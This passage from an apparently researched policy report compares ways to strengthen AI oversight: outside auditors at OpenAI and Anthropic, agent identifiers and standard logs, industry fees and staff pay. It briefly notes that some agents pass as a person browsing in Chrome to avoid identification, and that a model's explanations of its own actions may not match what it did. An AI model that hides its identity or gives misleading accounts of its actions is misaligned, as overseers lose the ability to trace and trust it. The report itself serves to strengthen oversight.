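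OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, on narrower terms. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has a six-week engagement and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's.

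In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He also argues that the rules governing accountants would disqualify many of METR's reviewers. Anthropic gave up its veto a month after he wrote, which addressed part of the criticism, but the company still decides whether the auditors may stay.

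The complaint about money applies less to METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Donors committed about $71 million to it in six months of 2026. Other auditors are less financially independent. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its assessments, but says that a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay. A pooled fund would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat experiment.

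METR's criticism of its host, Anthropic, shows that an auditor can be candid without such protection. But Anthropic volunteered for scrutiny, and a company with more to hide could choose a more lenient auditor or none. To address this, the AI Office could appoint the experts itself, as EU law allows. These auditors would supply expertise the Office lacks and show it more of what happens inside companies, but it would still need a few people who can tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

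### Identifiers and logs in a common format

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers, so that a seller such as the wholesaler in the first example could find out which agent had placed a suspicious order. Neither sorting software nor METR's team could identify the agent. The company that runs an agent would attach an identifier to each request the agent sends. A seller's system would check that the identifier was genuine and store it with the order. The identifier would link to a record of who runs the agent, which model it uses and whom to contact. An official with a complaint could then ask the right company for the right log, instead of writing to every provider.

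The 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and other co-authors, adds proposals for tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certifying how it behaves, and undoing some of its actions.

Parts of this exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites with a secret digital key, and sites can use a matching public key to confirm that the requests came from OpenAI. The signature does not identify the customer who sent the agent or link to a log. In February 2026 the American centre now called CAISSI began an initiative on standards for agents, including how they should prove their identity, but it cannot require anyone to adopt the results. Mills also recommended that the FCA work on permissions and authentication for agents that handle money, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI driven change* (2026). The nearest full-scale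 system is still the audit trail for American share trading, which tracks orders and took 14 years to complete.

An identifier is of little use if the log linked to it is missing or unreadable. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. They concede that recording everything would be too expensive for, say, a bank whose agents check thousands of new customers a day, and propose detailed logs only where mistakes would do serious harm. Network engineers made a similar compromise when they began recording perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Such sampling would usually miss the log that could settle a particular customer's complaint.

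Automatic checks now need less computing power. Anthropic's filters for forbidden content once added 23% to the computing power needed to run a model. The company reduced this to about 1% by checking all traffic lightly and examining only the suspicious part in depth. Recognising forbidden content is easier than recognising an unfair refusal of credit, so an authority should not expect the same saving for every kind of harm.

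Reed and colleagues warn that a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation, but that this "has no necessary connection with the truth". A standard log should therefore record what the agent read and did, and investigators should treat its stated reasons as a clue at most.

Privacy is the most serious objection to identifiers. A permanent identifier for a person's agent would let shops, and anyone who obtained their records, connect that person's purchases with their medical questions and job applications. The audit trail's solution, in which officials see only a code and ask for the name when they need it, could also work for identifiers if they changed with every task. Srikumar and Nguyen want the designers of the format to decide in advance what it records, who may read the records and how long companies keep them.

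Identifiers are also easy to evade. Fraudsters will not sign their agents, and a business running an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider to require it. Websites and payment companies could refuse unsigned agents or limit what they may do. That would work when an agent announces itself or has to pay, but not when it looks like a person using Chrome, as some agents do. Identifiers would therefore help less with crime than with mistakes by legitimate companies, such as those behind the shop, the recruitment agent and the office assistant that leaked data.

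### Fees on the industry and freedom over pay

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company that applies to sell a new drug pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $4.7 million if the application requires clinical data. The FDA spends the money on reviewers and related costs, and in return commits to deadlines. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry.

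The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills companies by the hour for licensing and inspection, at a little over $300 in 2025, and charges power plants an annual fee. By law it must recover nearly all of its budget through these fees, with some exceptions. But Congress decides how much it may spend, so the commission can't increase its budget by inspecting more.

Fees from drug companies paid for more capacity at the FDA. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, though other changes may have contributed. The companies were paying for faster approval, so the drop is little evidence of whether fees help an agency find violations.

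An agency funded by the industry it regulates may become reluctant to displease it. The FDA agreed to review deadlines in exchange for industry fees, and those deadlines give some reason for concern. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines are a greater danger than the fees themselves. Companies that pay fees can also appeal to lawmakers. In 2024 Congress ordered the nuclear commission to cut its hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half.

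A levy avoids some of this, because a company owes it whether or not the regulator approves anything. The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court did not reject the idea of a fee.

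A similar levy could easily pay for the AI Office's enforcement staff. Raising the two enforcement units from 72 people to the proposed 200 would cost about €19 million a year, assuming €150,000 per post. If 30 providers split this equally, each would pay €640,000. That is a very small amount for OpenAI or Google but a significant one for a start-up, so the levy would have to rise with a company's size.

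A larger budget would not let the AI Office pay engineers more, because EU staff rules fix their salaries. The British government relaxed its pay rules for the UK AI Security Institute, and the institute recruited quickly. But the institute also had more money from the start and is in London, where many AI specialists already live, so it is unclear how many of its staff came because of the pay.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

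Outside auditing is the only approach supported by a randomised experiment, the one in Gujarat, but no AI company has accepted all the conditions that the factories' auditors worked under. METR's review adds direct evidence from the AI industry that outsiders with access can correct a company's account of its own safeguards. Fees and flexible pay have a longer record, but it consists of before-and-after comparisons in which other things also changed. The evidence for supervisory technology is mainly time savings reported by its users. Identifiers for agents are barely past the design stage.

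| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Shortage it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside auditors | Gujarat experiment; METR's reviews of Anthropic | Expertise, and visibility inside companies |
| 2 | Fees and flexible pay | Faster drug reviews; recruitment at the UK institute | Resources, and expertise if pay rises |
| 3 | Supervisory technology | Analysis time cut from hours to minutes | Resources |
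| 4 | Identifiers and standard logs | Audit trail for American shares | Visibility of agents in use |

Identifiers for agents have the least evidence of the four remedies, but they are the only one that would show an authority which agents are running and who is responsible for them. A regulator could test them within months. It could ask a few dozen companies whose agents make payments to take part, give half of the agents identifiers and standard logs, and have testers stage the same faulty orders in both halves. Officials who did not know the answers would then try to trace each order to the company responsible. Comparing how often they succeeded and how long they took in each half would show what identifiers add before anyone made them compulsory.
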